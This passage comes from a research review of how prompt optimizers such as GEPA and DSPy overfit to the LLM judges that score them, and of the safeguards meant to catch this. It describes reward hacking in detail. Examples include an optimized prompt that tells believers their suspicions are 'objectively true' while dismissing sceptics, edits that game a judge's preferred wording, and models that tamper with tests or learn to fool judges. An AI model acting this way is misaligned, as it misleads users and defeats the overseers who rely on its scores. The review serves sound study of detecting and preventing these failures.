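Finally, he plants cases like the one with the full stop. No system can pass them without cheating, so a perfect score sets off a search for leaked answers. The check works even if nobody knows how the answers leaked, although a system that cheated selectively could avoid the search by failing the planted cases.

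These checks use few tokens (the units of text that models process) compared with running the tests. In a run on the 100-case suite, the three models used about 15,000 tokens, while the evaluation used about 45 million.

### What the safeguards caught

Wahi recorded 13 rejections or reversals across the roughly fifty rounds.

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
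| The edit told the system to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| The edit replaced a scoring rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
| The system passed an impossible case by copying a saved answer | 1 |

The Teacher's approval guarantees little about an edit's effect. It approved all six edits that lowered the pass rate, including one that cut a suite's rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The Teacher reads the edit but can't observe what the edit does to the system's answers.

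Wahi overstates some of the 13 events by presenting them as bad prompts that the checks kept out of use. Both rejections for too many examples happened because the models' instructions allowed three new examples per round, while the program allowed only one. The placeholder appeared in a prompt for a judge that Wahi was tuning. Elsewhere in the report, he writes that automated selection chose that prompt and that only a human audit caught it.

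The rejections also don't show that PROCTOR produces better prompts than a simpler loop would. A loop that only reran the tests and reversed harmful edits would presumably have caught the six falls too. Wahi leaves the comparison with a control optimizer to a companion paper.

### Would they have caught the copied vocabulary?

None of the 13 events involved an edit that exploited the judge's bias toward certain wording. The fixed checks would probably have allowed the keyword edit, because an instruction to begin each explanation with standard terms can be a single edit that adds no examples, needs no tools and leaves the output format unchanged. The pass rate would rise when the suite was rerun, so the orchestrator would keep the edit.

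Wahi suggests that the held-out cases can reveal gross failures of this kind afterwards, but the same judge also grades the held-out cases. An impossible case wouldn't reveal the problem either, because standard vocabulary doesn't help the system produce an absurd answer.

The remaining check is the Teacher, which could reject the new text for adding nothing or accept it because the standard names for defects look like legitimate knowledge of the field. Wahi warns that the Teacher shares the weaknesses of any judge and reads edits written to persuade it. If it rejects an edit, the editing model can use its objections to write a version that it will accept. A limit of three attempts reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

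Wahi lists the underlying weakness, that the judge fails correct reasons because of their wording, as a problem with no settled remedy. He also lists the judge's tendency to rank trivial defects above serious ones as an open problem. In one contract, the system flagged an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal as the main violation, but the judge failed the system for not flagging a stray semicolon. For a third weakness, the judge's excessive leniency, he proposes mandatory limits on scores and a debate between models, but he has not measured whether they work.

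The same evidence that exposed the keyword edit could be used for a simpler alarm. A program could track the pass rate for explanations alongside the accuracy of the system's findings, and request human review when only the pass rate jumps. This would produce some false alarms, since explanations sometimes do improve without the findings becoming more accurate. But the judge doesn't control the accuracy measure, and none of the fixed checks on edits uses a measure independent of the judge.

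### How far the results generalize

Wahi considers only one held-out result strong enough to support the claim that the improvements carry over to new cases. It comes from the 100-case suite, which he split into 81 training cases and 19 held-out ones. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 points on the held-out cases. He argues that such similar gains are unlikely to be a coincidence.

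The held-out gain amounts to only two cases. A difference of one case would have made it 5.3 or 15.8 points. Wahi says that rerunning an unchanged suite typically moves the result by at most one case, so the gain is only slightly larger than ordinary variation. The safeguards rejected nothing during this run, so it can't show that they helped. His other suites had either four to eight held-out cases or no held-out set.

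The report also has a single author, and its data and software are private, so nobody else can reproduce its numbers. Each pass rate comes from one run, and all the models come from the same family. Wahi collected the failures while doing other work and warns that their number doesn't show how common each type is. These limits weaken the exact figures for the keyword edit more than the explanation of how it works, which is easy to understand. Others could test that explanation by giving a judge the same text with and without the standard terms.

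### Reports from other companies

 

Decagon, which sells customer service agents, used GEPA to tune a classifier that checks conversations for invented or inconsistent answers. *Optimizing GEPA for production* (Wang, 2026) reports that a search with 500 examples produced a prompt 75% longer than the one produced with 100 examples split between training and validation, and that the longer prompt performed 2% worse on held-out data. Wang attributes this to the optimizer adding a rule for one unusual case after another. The dataset had just over 600 labelled examples, so the held-out set may have been so small that the 2% difference was only a few answers.

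Decagon then limited prompts to 1,500 characters, which cut their length from over 5,000 characters to about 1,000. Wang credits the limit with better generalization, but the shorter prompt scored 0.8% lower. The result is stronger evidence that the limit makes prompts shorter and faster than that it makes them better. Decagon scored prompts against correct labels throughout, so any overfitting was to the data rather than to a judge.

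*How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy* (Wang and Meyerzon, 2026) describes a more literal kind of memorization at Dropbox. When the team tuned a judge that rates how relevant a document is to a search, the optimizer copied keywords, usernames and whole phrases from the training documents into the judge's prompt. This helped on the training examples but not on others. Some candidate prompts also changed the rating scale from 1–5 to 1–3 or 1–4. The team added instructions that forbade both, but gives no figures on how well they worked. The score measured agreement with human ratings, so this was also overfitting to the data, even though the prompt belonged to a judge.

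Dropbox also optimized a prompt in a way that could overfit to a judge. Its *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses* describes adjusting judges to match human labels, then using their scores to optimize a chat assistant's prompt. Dropbox reports that users benefited. Users' ratings or behaviour would be a good independent measure of such a gain, provided the comparison separates the new prompt's effect from those of other changes.

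Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million customers, tested its results directly on customers, whose opinions are much harder to raise with wording that a judge scores highly. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Moneda and Alcobaça, 2026) reports a large A/B test, which compares versions of a service on different groups of customers. For questions about card delivery, the AI agent's Net Promoter Score, which measures how willing customers are to recommend a service, rose by 37 points.

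However, Nubank used GEPA to tune its judges, while people helped revise the agents' prompts. A person can discard an edit that raises the judge's score without improving the agent. The test also measured the effect of a broader programme that changed what information the agents received. The test shows that judges can help a team improve a product, but not that an automatic search against the same judges would have done as well.

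Published successes are a poor guide to how often judge overfitting happens. The GEPA project's own *Showcase* page lists dozens of applications and invites readers to submit success stories. It also credits GEPA with improving a small model, but Wang and Meyerzon attribute that improvement to MIPROv2. Teams have less reason to publish failures, and a team that looks only at its judge's scores may not know that it has failed. Without the precision figures, Wahi's rise from 23.1% to 80.0% would have looked like a success.

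## Can a person see the exploit by reading the optimized prompt?

A person can sometimes see the exploit by reading the optimized prompt. If a model exploits a scoring flaw only when instructed to, the prompt usually contains that instruction in plain English, and deleting it usually reduces the exploitation. But the instruction can look like ordinary style advice, and if the model was already exploiting the flaw before the search began, the prompt may not mention it. The main evidence comes from a study in which the researchers built the flaws themselves and so knew what to look for.

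### Why an exploit might be readable

*Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) compares GEPA with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Both methods can produce reward hacking. Reinforcement learning stores the strategy in the weights, which are very hard to interpret. GEPA changes only the system prompt, so whatever it has learned must be in that text, which a language model wrote. Agrawal and colleagues had argued that the interpretability of language helps a model learn, and Biddulph and Carroll want to use the same property to inspect what was learned.

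The usual way to catch reward hacking is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. But a model can make a quick decision without writing down why, and its reasoning about a rare input appears only when that input comes up. A prompt, by contrast, is a single document that someone can read in advance and edit.

The words that changed the model's behaviour must be in the prompt, but they don't have to describe the change, so a person could read them and still miss the exploit.

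### Three flawed rewards

Biddulph and Carroll tested GEPA in three environments, each with a reward they had made exploitable on purpose:

- **Hinted MMLU** uses multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Half of the questions include a hint that points to a wrong answer. The reward favours following the hint when there is one and answering correctly otherwise, which a program can check.
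- **Targeted Sycophancy** has simulated users who ask about false or speculative ideas. Notes on past conversations show whether each user trusts AI advice blindly or checks it. The reward favours agreeing with the trusting users. It also has written criteria for replies to sceptical users, such as suggesting that they talk to a human. Checking criteria like these in free text normally takes a judge.
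- **Word Chain** asks for a chain of words in which neighbours form a phrase, such as ROCK, ROLL, DICE, along with a critique of each link. A judge reads the critique, and may reject a link because the model has admitted a weakness. The model can therefore score higher by insisting that every link is sound.

Word Chain bears most directly on judge overfitting because its exploit works by misleading the judge. In the other two environments, the reward itself is misspecified, so even a judge that applied it perfectly would reward bad behaviour.

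### What the optimized prompts contained

In Targeted Sycophancy, GEPA produced a prompt with a complete decision procedure for the model, which starts by searching the user's history and classifying the user as "The Skeptic" or "The Believer". The prompt instructs the model to tell sceptics that their suspicion is a delusion, a stress reaction or a thinking error, and to tell believers that their suspicion is "objectively true", with references to covert surveillance and quantum mechanics. Most readers would see that something was wrong without knowing anything about the reward.

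The same prompt has a long list of formatting rules, including heavy use of bold type and a ban on section headers. To make such prompts easier to inspect, Biddulph and Carroll developed an automatic method for removing passages that don't contribute to the reward. In their published example, the method removes the formatting rules and keeps the procedure for sorting users.

The researchers then compared GEPA's prompts with models trained by reinforcement learning that exploited the rewards about as often. They checked whether GEPA's prompts described the exploit and whether the trained models' chains of thought mentioned it. In all three environments, a "significant majority" of the prompts that caused frequent exploitation described it. The trained models' chains of thought mentioned it less consistently. In Targeted Sycophancy, they sometimes stated that the model didn't believe the user's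 idea, but very rarely mentioned treating users differently according to how trusting they were.

This comparison was likely to favour prompts, because Biddulph and Carroll deliberately chose environments where a model can exploit the reward without reasoning about it. They note that cheating on a coding task usually takes planning, which the chain of thought tends to reveal. The result therefore doesn't show that prompts are generally more revealing than the chain of thought.

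### Deleting the exploit

Once an exploit is visible, someone can try to delete it. In the experiments a language model removed the passages that described the exploit and left the rest of the prompt alone. Biddulph and Carroll call this sanitization. They report that it generally had three effects:

- the reward that GEPA had optimized went down;
- the true reward, which measures what the researchers actually wanted, went up;
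- the model exploited the flaw less often.

The text of the post gives only the direction of these changes, so we can't tell from it how much of the useful gain survived. A repaired prompt can beat the exploitative one on true reward just by doing less harm. Biddulph and Carroll conclude in their abstract that GEPA's legitimate improvements survived, but to show this, the repaired prompt also has to beat the original prompt from before the search.

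The repaired sycophancy prompt in the post no longer sorts users, but it still tells the model to state that there is "no scientific evidence" and to cite psychology, stress and fatigue. That instruction used to apply only to sceptics and now applies to everyone. This works for a test in which users ask about false or speculative ideas, but a user with a well-founded suspicion would get the same dismissal, and the test wouldn't count it as a failure. The example is only an illustration, since the researchers shortened that prompt before sanitizing it and didn't combine the two steps in their experiments.

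*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a related result, although it concerns trained models rather than optimized prompts. The researchers trained two small Qwen models on arithmetic puzzles that the models could pass by tampering with the test. During training, every puzzle ended with the sentence "If you do this without errors, the test will pass perfectly." Both models exploited the loophole nearly 100% of the time when the sentence was present, but almost never when the researchers removed it. Deleting one sentence can therefore have a very large effect, though these models had learned to cheat with it present. The sentence looks harmless, so a reader would have had little reason to delete it.

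### Can a harmless-looking instruction carry an exploit?

A person can see the exploit by reading the prompt, and Biddulph and Carroll found several examples in their own prompts. In a few cases, the model used to sanitize the prompts removed the main description of an exploit but left other text that still encouraged it, so exploitation fell but didn't stop.

Some of this text was sample answers that showed the behaviour without explaining it. In the multiple-choice environment, the hint was sometimes a fake Python script that appeared to grade the answer. A prompt that called the model "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the script's answer more often. In Targeted Sycophancy, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience.

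The jargon instruction is a particular problem for the shortening method. The full sycophancy prompt contains the same list of jargon, but the shortened version omits it, which suggests that the list added little to the reward while the explicit instructions were there. Yet similar wording could sustain the exploit after those instructions were removed. When two passages have the same effect, deleting either one may change nothing, so a test that removes one passage at a time can miss both.

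An exploit can be hard to spot because it looks like ordinary prompt content. The copied vocabulary in Wahi's contract reviews could be mistaken for professional terminology, and TextGrad's requirement of exactly 65 sentences could look like a length preference. In Word Chain, an instruction to sound confident would look like advice on tone unless the reader knew that the judge penalized admitted weaknesses.

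Prompts can also be completely unreadable and still work. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) describes optimized strings that look like nonsense but have the same effect as ordinary prompts, often even on a different model. *Evil twins are not that evil* adds that such strings are partly intelligible, since the last token often makes sense and strongly affects the output. Biddulph and Carroll never saw a completely unreadable prompt from GEPA, and they don't expect one unless someone trains the prompt-writing model to produce it. The more realistic worry with GEPA is a prompt that is easy to read but has an effect the reader doesn't anticipate.

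### When the prompt contains no exploit

An optimizer doesn't need to request behaviour that the model already shows. An early version of Biddulph and Carroll's Word Chain asked the model to assess its phrases "with a ruthlessly critical eye". The model often skipped the critique even before optimization, so it already benefited from the flaw and GEPA didn't need to mention it. Biddulph and Carroll then changed the request to demand as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid. The model now had to change its behaviour to use the exploit, which made the exploit more likely to appear in the prompt.

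Developers looking for flaws in their own scoring can't always make such a change, because they don't know which behaviour to suppress. In Wahi's five-output calculation, the most harmful errors were also hard to spot by reading the prompt, because they concerned common behaviour and a small prompt change was enough to exploit them.

Even an explicit ban in the prompt may not prevent exploitation. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on three puzzles that they could win by cheating. The models cheated less when instructed to follow the rules, and even less when explicitly forbidden to hack, but the paper still describes prompting as less effective than expected. Judging whether a prompt is safe therefore requires reading the outputs as well.

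### Would a reader who didn't know the flaw find it?

Biddulph and Carroll argue that careful human inspection is feasible because each run produces only one prompt, and that a person could notice odd passages and think about what they might do. Their experiments don't show whether a person would spot an exploit this way, because they checked prompts for strategies they already knew about. Inspection is a reasonable approach for a short prompt, but it is harder for the long, repetitive prompts that Singhal and colleagues say existing optimizers tend to produce, in which one exploitative line may sit among dozens of useless ones.

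The evidence from language models that read prompts is discouraging. In Wahi's production loops, the reviewing model approved all six edits that went on to lower the pass rate. In a GEPA run on GSM8K reported in *Reflection in the Dark* (2026), the reflection model could read the defective starting prompt, yet accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%. The paper argues that GEPA's search remains a black box even though its prompts are text, because GEPA doesn't label the reason for each change. The paper's method, VISTA, proposes labelled explanations of what is wrong before rewriting the prompt, and it reached 87.57% from the same starting prompt. These cases involve falling accuracy rather than exploits, and human readers might do better.

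Researchers could test fairly easily whether people can spot exploits. They would run an optimizer against sound and flawed judges, shuffle the resulting prompts, and ask readers who know only the task to mark suspicious passages. False alarms would matter as much as misses, because a reader who objects to every strict instruction would find most exploits but also delete much of what made the prompt useful.

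### Does a visible exploit prove an effect on the score?

A person cannot see the exploit by reading the optimized prompt. In the previous DSPy study, the research agent's prompts contained an answer key that looked like blatant cheating but apparently raised the score very little. An optimizer keeps or rejects whole prompts, so a useless passage can remain because it was added along with a useful one.

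To find out whether a passage matters, someone has to remove it and rerun the prompt, often many times. *p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the variation in reward between system prompts into a part from randomness in the model's responses and a part from real differences between the prompts. The random part can easily hide the effect of a single sentence. Suppose a prompt passes about half the time and deleting a sentence lowers the true pass rate by 5 points. With 50 independent runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.25/50), or 10 points. Reducing it to 2.5 points would take 800 runs of each version. Using the same questions for both versions can reduce that number, but a handful of reruns will rarely show whether a sentence affects the pass rate.

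Shortening the prompt is subject to the same noise, and the flawed score also determines which text is kept. Shortening could therefore remove an instruction that protects users but earns no reward. A shortened prompt is useful for finding exploits, but the full prompt may be safer to repair and deploy.

### What the prompt leaves out

Biddulph and Carroll also used GEPA to study what a different model had learned. They trained this "teacher" model on the same task with reinforcement learning and gave GEPA examples of its work. This improved GEPA's results even without the teacher's chain of thought, so the method could also help with models whose reasoning is missing or unreadable.

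The teacher narrowed the gap with reinforcement learning, but in two of the three environments no optimized prompt earned as much reward. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that some strategies may be hard to put into words. If so, a prompt could clearly describe part of what the teacher had learned and omit the rest, with no sign that anything was missing.

A commenter on the post asked how much of the teacher's behaviour failed to carry over and whether tools that examine a model's internal activity could describe that part. An author replied that he would like to pursue the commenter's research directions but wasn't sure how that analysis would work. The commenter also suggested repeating the search with different random seeds to see whether it produces similar prompts. An exploit that appeared in most runs would be strong evidence of a flaw in the reward, while one that appeared once might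 be an accident of the search.

The same commenter was glad that GEPA isn't trained to evade inspection. That is true as long as people read the prompt only after the search has ended. If they reject a prompt with an obvious exploit and let the search continue against the same judge, the judge still rewards the exploit. More and more of the prompts that get through will contain exploits the readers failed to notice.

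## Does tuning the judge to human labels solve the problem?

Tuning a judge's prompt to human labels only partly solves the problem. It can correct the judge's frequent errors, but the gains may be small or limited to the examples used for tuning. The labels also show only how well the judge grades ordinary outputs, and its accuracy can fall sharply once an optimizer starts producing outputs that score well with it.

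### The second loop

In this loop, the prompt being revised is the judge's own:

1. People score a set of outputs.
2. The judge scores the same outputs.
3. A program measures how closely the two sets of scores agree.
4. A person or a language model studies the disagreements and rewrites the judge's prompt.
5. The loop repeats, and the prompt with the best agreement wins.

Wahi uses two measures of agreement. Exact agreement is the share of items that the judge and the reference score identically. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the two scores. If people score three outputs 4, 2 and 5 and the judge scores all of them 4, exact agreement is one in three and the mean absolute error is (0 + 2 + 1)/3 = 1.

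Other researchers had already built loops like this. *AutoRefine* (2026) names AutoCalibrate and EvalGen as earlier methods that relied on human labels. AutoRefine itself tunes judges of code using what later happened to the code.

The human labels act as an answer key. If tuning a judge's prompt improves its agreement with those labels but the gain disappears on new items, that is data overfitting, even though the prompt is a judge's.

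### Six rounds of tuning a code judge

Wahi ran this loop on a judge that rates code from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness. The judge was too lenient. It gave a 4 for robustness to a program that kept reserving memory without releasing it, which eventually causes a crash. The human expert gave that program a 1. The judge also gave a 4 to a program that contained passwords and silently discarded every error, and praised its error handling as defensive.

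Wahi tested six versions of the judge's prompt on 54 code repositories. The number of exact matches below is calculated from his percentages.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches | Exact agreement | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting rubric | 25 | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 24 | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks | 25 | 46.3% | 0.69 |
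| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for a second type of leak | 23 | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before the score | 28 | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Rounds 2 to 5 changed what the judge was told to value, and exact agreement stayed between 42.6% and 46.3%, a difference of two repositories. Round 6 kept the same rubric but made the judge write its explanation before its score instead of after it. Wahi argues that when a judge gives its score first, it then writes the explanation to justify that score. This might also explain why the verification steps in round 4 had so little effect, since the score still came first.

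The improvement in round 6 is plausible but uncertain. Round 6 had five more exact matches than round 5 and three more than the start. Even if the new order corrected five scores and spoiled none, chance alone would produce five changes in the same direction about 6% of the time, assuming each change was equally likely to help or hurt. The fall in the mean absolute error supports Wahi's explanation, but each of those figures also comes from a single run.

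### Overfitting the labelled examples

During tuning, the prompt from round 6 reached 80% exact agreement with human labels on a small subset of repositories, compared with 51.9% on all 54. Wahi gives the subset's size as 15 in one place and 10 in another.

If the subset was part of the 54, the drop was larger than these figures show, because the 51.9% includes the tuning examples. If the subset had 15 repositories, the judge matched 12 of them and only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. If it had 10, the judge matched 8 of them and 20 of the other 44, or 45%.

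Overfitting may not be the only cause. Senior engineers scored 15 of the 54 repositories, and a model that Wahi had tuned to match their scores labelled the other 39. If the judge was tuned on those same 15 repositories, the comparison changes the source of the labels as well as the examples. A judge that agreed perfectly with the engineers would still lose points wherever the labelling model was wrong.

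The labelling model's scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' scores on average. If all scores are whole numbers, at most 30% of the model's labels could have been wrong on the repositories where Wahi measured this. Wrong labels could explain some of the fall from 80% to about 41%, but probably not all of it.

A separate study found a similar drop using only human labels. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), researchers tuned a judge's prompt on 540 outputs they had labelled for faithfulness to the input data, using a DeepSeek model as the judge. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. DeepSeek's agreement fell from 0.555 on the tuning examples to 0.350 on 108 held-out ones. A Kimi model scored 0.712 and 0.711 on the same two sets, so the researchers chose Kimi as the judge.

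Many teams have too few labels to run this check well. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used 20 labelled questions to tune a judge with DSPy and ten to evaluate it. Agreement rose from 0.80 to 0.86, but one or two unusual questions could change a gain that small.

### The empty rubric that won

The measure of agreement can also reward a useless judge. In an early version of Wahi's loop, the optimizer replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without any of the required scores, and the program that read the scores silently entered a 3 for every quality.

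The mean absolute error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop selected the empty prompt. A constant score can win because it avoids large errors. Suppose engineers give three programs 2, 3 and 4, while a lenient judge gives them 4, 4 and 5. The judge's mean absolute error is 1.33. Giving every program a 3 reduces the error to 0.67, although it doesn't show which program is better.

This failure came from the program's default score, which had unintentionally become part of the metric, and not from the rubric or the labels. Checking whether the judge ranked programs in the right order would have exposed the problem, because identical scores produce no ranking.

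### Dropbox's relevance judge

Dropbox avoided this problem by counting an unreadable response as completely wrong. Its relevance judge rates documents from 1 to 5. Wang and Meyerzon wanted to move the judge from OpenAI's o3 to the cheaper gpt-oss-120b, but the prompt written for o3 worked less well with the new model.

Wang and Meyerzon used GEPA to adapt the prompt. For each disagreement, GEPA received the size and direction of the error, the human rater's explanation and the judge's reasoning. The average squared error, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 8.83 to 4.86. If 100 corresponds to the largest possible gap, four points, the typical error fell from about 1.2 points to 0.9. Wang and Meyerzon don't say whether these figures come from examples the optimizer had not used.

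Wang and Meyerzon used the feedback on each example to ask for general rules and to forbid copied phrases and changes to the rating scale.

The Dropbox team restricted the optimizer further when tuning the o3 judge, which other Dropbox systems already relied on. People explained the judge's largest errors, and the team turned those explanations into one-line rules. One rule lowered the rating of documents more than a year old unless they were clearly still useful. The optimizer could choose which rules to include but couldn't write its own. This prevented it from copying phrases from documents into the prompt, though it could still choose a set of rules that happened to suit the labelled examples.

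Dropbox's largest improvement came from a much smaller model, gemma-3-12b, and may mostly reflect better formatting. MIPROv2 reduced the number of unreadable responses from 358 of 856 to 9, and the error fell from 46.88 to 17.26. If each unreadable response counted as an error of 100, those responses contributed about 42 points of the original error, and the average error on readable responses rose from about 9 to 16. Some of that rise could be because the newly readable responses concerned harder documents. Wang and Meyerzon concluded that the model was too weak for their most demanding uses.

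### Why standard optimizers failed at Snowflake

Snowflake's *Eval-Guided Optimization of LLM Judges for the RAG Triad* reports less success with standard tools. The company's judges assess systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. One checks whether the retrieved text is relevant, another whether the text supports the answer, and a third whether the answer addresses the question. All three used GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed.

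The standard optimizers in DSPy and TextGrad failed to improve these judges. The worked examples that DSPy added to the prompts did not seem to help on new inputs. TextGrad's criticisms of different examples often conflicted, so the rewrites had no consistent direction.

The team got better results by choosing examples with the same kind of error. The judge, which scored whether a text supports an answer, accepted too many unsupported statements, so they tuned it on a dataset where this happened especially often. They also had GPT-4o write a scoring function that penalized false acceptances more heavily. After 15 rounds, TextGrad had added two instructions to the prompt, one to consider indirect evidence and one to give high scores only when there was clear support.

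The table shows the results before and after tuning. Precision is the share of accepted items that deserved acceptance, recall is the share of deserving items that the judge accepted, and F1 combines the two.

| What the judge checks | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the text supports the answer | 0.624 → 0.783 | 0.878 → 0.852 | 0.723 → 0.808 |
| Whether the retrieved text is relevant | 0.472 → 0.513 | 0.903 → 0.866 | 0.620 → 0.644 |
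| Whether the answer addresses the question | 1.000 → 0.992 | 0.605 → 0.655 | 0.754 → 0.789 |

The first result is the most convincing because it comes from 11,000 held-out examples. Snowflake describes testing the final prompts for the other two judges on the whole dataset, which would include examples used in the search.

One line that the optimizer added to a relevance judge's prompt warned against false negatives "as they are heavily penalized". This describes the optimizer's scoring function, not what makes an answer relevant. The line may still have helped by making the judge less strict.

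The Snowflake and Dropbox posts show what each company tried on its own data, and don't indicate how often such tuning works elsewhere.

### Tuning for several criteria at once

A judge often has to score several qualities, and improving its instructions for one can affect the others. In *When Gradients Collide*, Darshan and Divekar (2026) extended TextGrad to tune a judge of news summaries on fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency. The judge was Qwen3-8B, and a larger Qwen3 model wrote the criticism and the new instructions. They used 160 summaries for tuning and 480 for evaluation, all with expert ratings.

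They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the judge and the experts rank the summaries in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. They compared five designs. One used a separate prompt for each criterion, and the other four used a shared prompt but differed in whether the criticism and rewriting handled the criteria separately or together. They ran each design with and without a check that rejected any new prompt with a larger error on a validation set.

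In six of the ten set-ups, no rewritten prompt beat the starting instruction, which asked only for a rating from 1 to 5. The best improvement came from separate prompts with the validation check, where the correlation rose from 0.274 to 0.305. Without the check, the correlation for one of the shared designs fell from 0.283 to 0.184 by the seventh step.

Darshan and Divekar identify two causes. The first is that criticism became vague when it covered several criteria at once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated how closely each piece of criticism focused on a single criterion, and the average fell from 9.0 out of 10 to 3.7 when one model call had to cover all four criteria. Those ratings also come from a language model, and Darshan and Divekar report no human check of them.

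The second cause is interference between instructions. The researchers took the best instruction for each criterion from the separate runs and put all four in one prompt. This combined prompt had a correlation of 0.220, below the 0.305 from the separate prompts and the 0.284 from the starting prompt. The fluency instruction had grown to about 800 tokens while the relevance instruction still had about four tokens, so the long instructions may have drawn the judge's attention away from the short ones.

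When Darshan and Divekar repeated the main experiment with stronger models (DeepSeek v4) and the validation check, all five designs improved. Separate prompts gained the most, rising from 0.287 to 0.403. The shared prompts started higher and gained less, but still finished slightly ahead, between 0.409 and 0.429. The lack of progress in the first experiment was therefore partly due to the models, and sharing a prompt doesn't necessarily lead to worse final agreement.

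### When the outputs change

Even a well-tuned judge can lose accuracy when the mix of outputs it grades changes. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, tested this with human-rated conversations between shoppers and chatbots. The judge scored 500 turns in sequence, and an optimizer periodically updated the judge's prompt using the human ratings collected so far. After turn 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of high and low human scores.

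In one of these tests, GPT-5.4-nano was the judge and the optimizer rewrote its scoring rubric. The tuned judge's error was 58% lower than the untuned judge's just before the change, 12% higher just after it, and 25% lower after further tuning. Some other combinations of judge and optimizer lost much less of their improvement. With a Gemma 4 judge and an optimizer called SIMBA, the error was 57% lower before the change and 43% lower just after it.

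Kleinkop and colleagues write that the losses are consistent with prompts becoming specialized to earlier feedback, but that their experiments don't establish overfitting as the cause. The updates also used immediate human ratings, which a working system would rarely have.

A prompt optimizer creates a similar change whenever it uses a judge, because it moves the outputs towards whatever that judge scores highly.

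### Outputs selected to please the judge

Wahi, Dropbox, Snowflake, and Darshan and Divekar all measured their judges' agreement with human labels on outputs that no optimizer had selected for high scores from those judges. The agreement figures for GPT-judge, the model that scored truthfulness in the APE experiment, have the same limitation.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise. Reward hacking occurs when optimization increases the bias. Human labels can reveal the bias in outputs people have labeled, but an optimizer may later produce outputs with a much larger bias.

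The five-output calculation in Wahi's theoretical paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, helps show which errors human labels would catch. Judge B overrates a worthless output that makes up half of what the model produces. Its mean absolute error on the original outputs is 0.46, which even a small set of labels would reveal. Judge A mainly overrates two outputs that together make up 4% of the total, so its error is only 0.05. A random sample of 54 outputs would miss output e, the one judge A overrates most, about 76% of the time.

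Tuning to human labels would therefore be most likely to correct judge B, which made prompt optimization harmful in that calculation. It could leave judge A's rare errors uncorrected, and a more powerful search could exploit them.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Chenyu Zhou, 2026) measured how this kind of pressure affects a judge's accuracy. Zhou trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to give answers to school maths problems that the same model, acting as the judge, would accept. The judge never saw the correct answers. Zhou also suppressed the model's written reasoning to keep its accuracy on the problems low, so that there would be plenty of wrong answers for the judge to accept.

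During training, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. Among wrong answers, acceptance rose from 65% to 91%. These rates imply that the judge's verdict matched the answer key about 48% of the time before training and 27% afterwards. A larger Qwen3 model that took no part in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers, so switching judges would have revealed only part of the problem.

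A second experiment suggests that a more accurate judge is harder to fool. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) trained two small models on maths problems against several judges, in 12 combinations. Before training, Wang measured how reliably each judge scored a correct answer above a wrong one. The more reliable judges tended to accept fewer wrong answers later (rank correlation −0.69).

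Even the best judge became much less reliable, accepting 16% of the smaller model's wrong answers at the start of training and 47% late in training. Two other judges were almost equally accurate at first, scoring the correct answer higher about 84% of the time, but late in training one accepted 76% of wrong answers and the other 86%. No combination ever raised accuracy on new problems by more than 4 points.

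These experiments changed the models' weights, which can alter behaviour more than a new prompt can. However, Zhou found the same pattern without training when a system generated several answers and kept the one the judge preferred. That is closer to how a prompt optimizer works. Wang's more and less accurate judges were different models, not one model with different prompts, so it remains untested whether tuning a judge's prompt to human labels makes it harder to fool.

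## Which safeguards have authors added since, and were they tested?

Authors have added several safeguards, but nearly all the tests measure overfitting to data rather than to a judge. The frameworks supply validation sets and advice on writing metrics. Later methods filter the criticism or check each rewrite before accepting it. Their prompts usually did better than TextGrad's on new questions, though often by only a few points. The most relevant test for judge overfitting is of PDO, an optimizer guided only by a judge. Judges from other model families scored its outputs higher than a competing method's, but the test didn't measure how much either method had improved on its starting prompt.

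### What the frameworks provide

DSPy's *GEPA in depth* and related documentation pages include one standard safeguard, a validation set separate from the training examples. The pages are undated, but Zhou and Cheng (2026) cite DSPy version 3.4.0 in *Explore More, Validate Less*.

DSPy's *Prompt Optimizing with GEPA* optimizes a program that writes haiku. Its metric checks eight properties, including the syllable count of each line and whether the poem uses few adjectives and articles. GEPA raised GPT-5.4-nano's score from 78.1% to 90.1%, above the 82.4% that the larger GPT-5.4 scored without optimization. The walkthrough uses only the training and validation sets, and it doesn't specify which examples produced the 90.1%. If they were the validation examples, some of the gain could be luck.

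The optimized prompt includes instructions to keep adjectives sparse and articles minimal, which are what the metric counts. A poem could follow both rules and still be dull, but because code performs most of the checks, that would be a flaw in the metric rather than judge overfitting. The walkthrough also suggests giving GEPA a judge's explanations of its verdicts, but it includes no procedure for comparing the judge with human raters.

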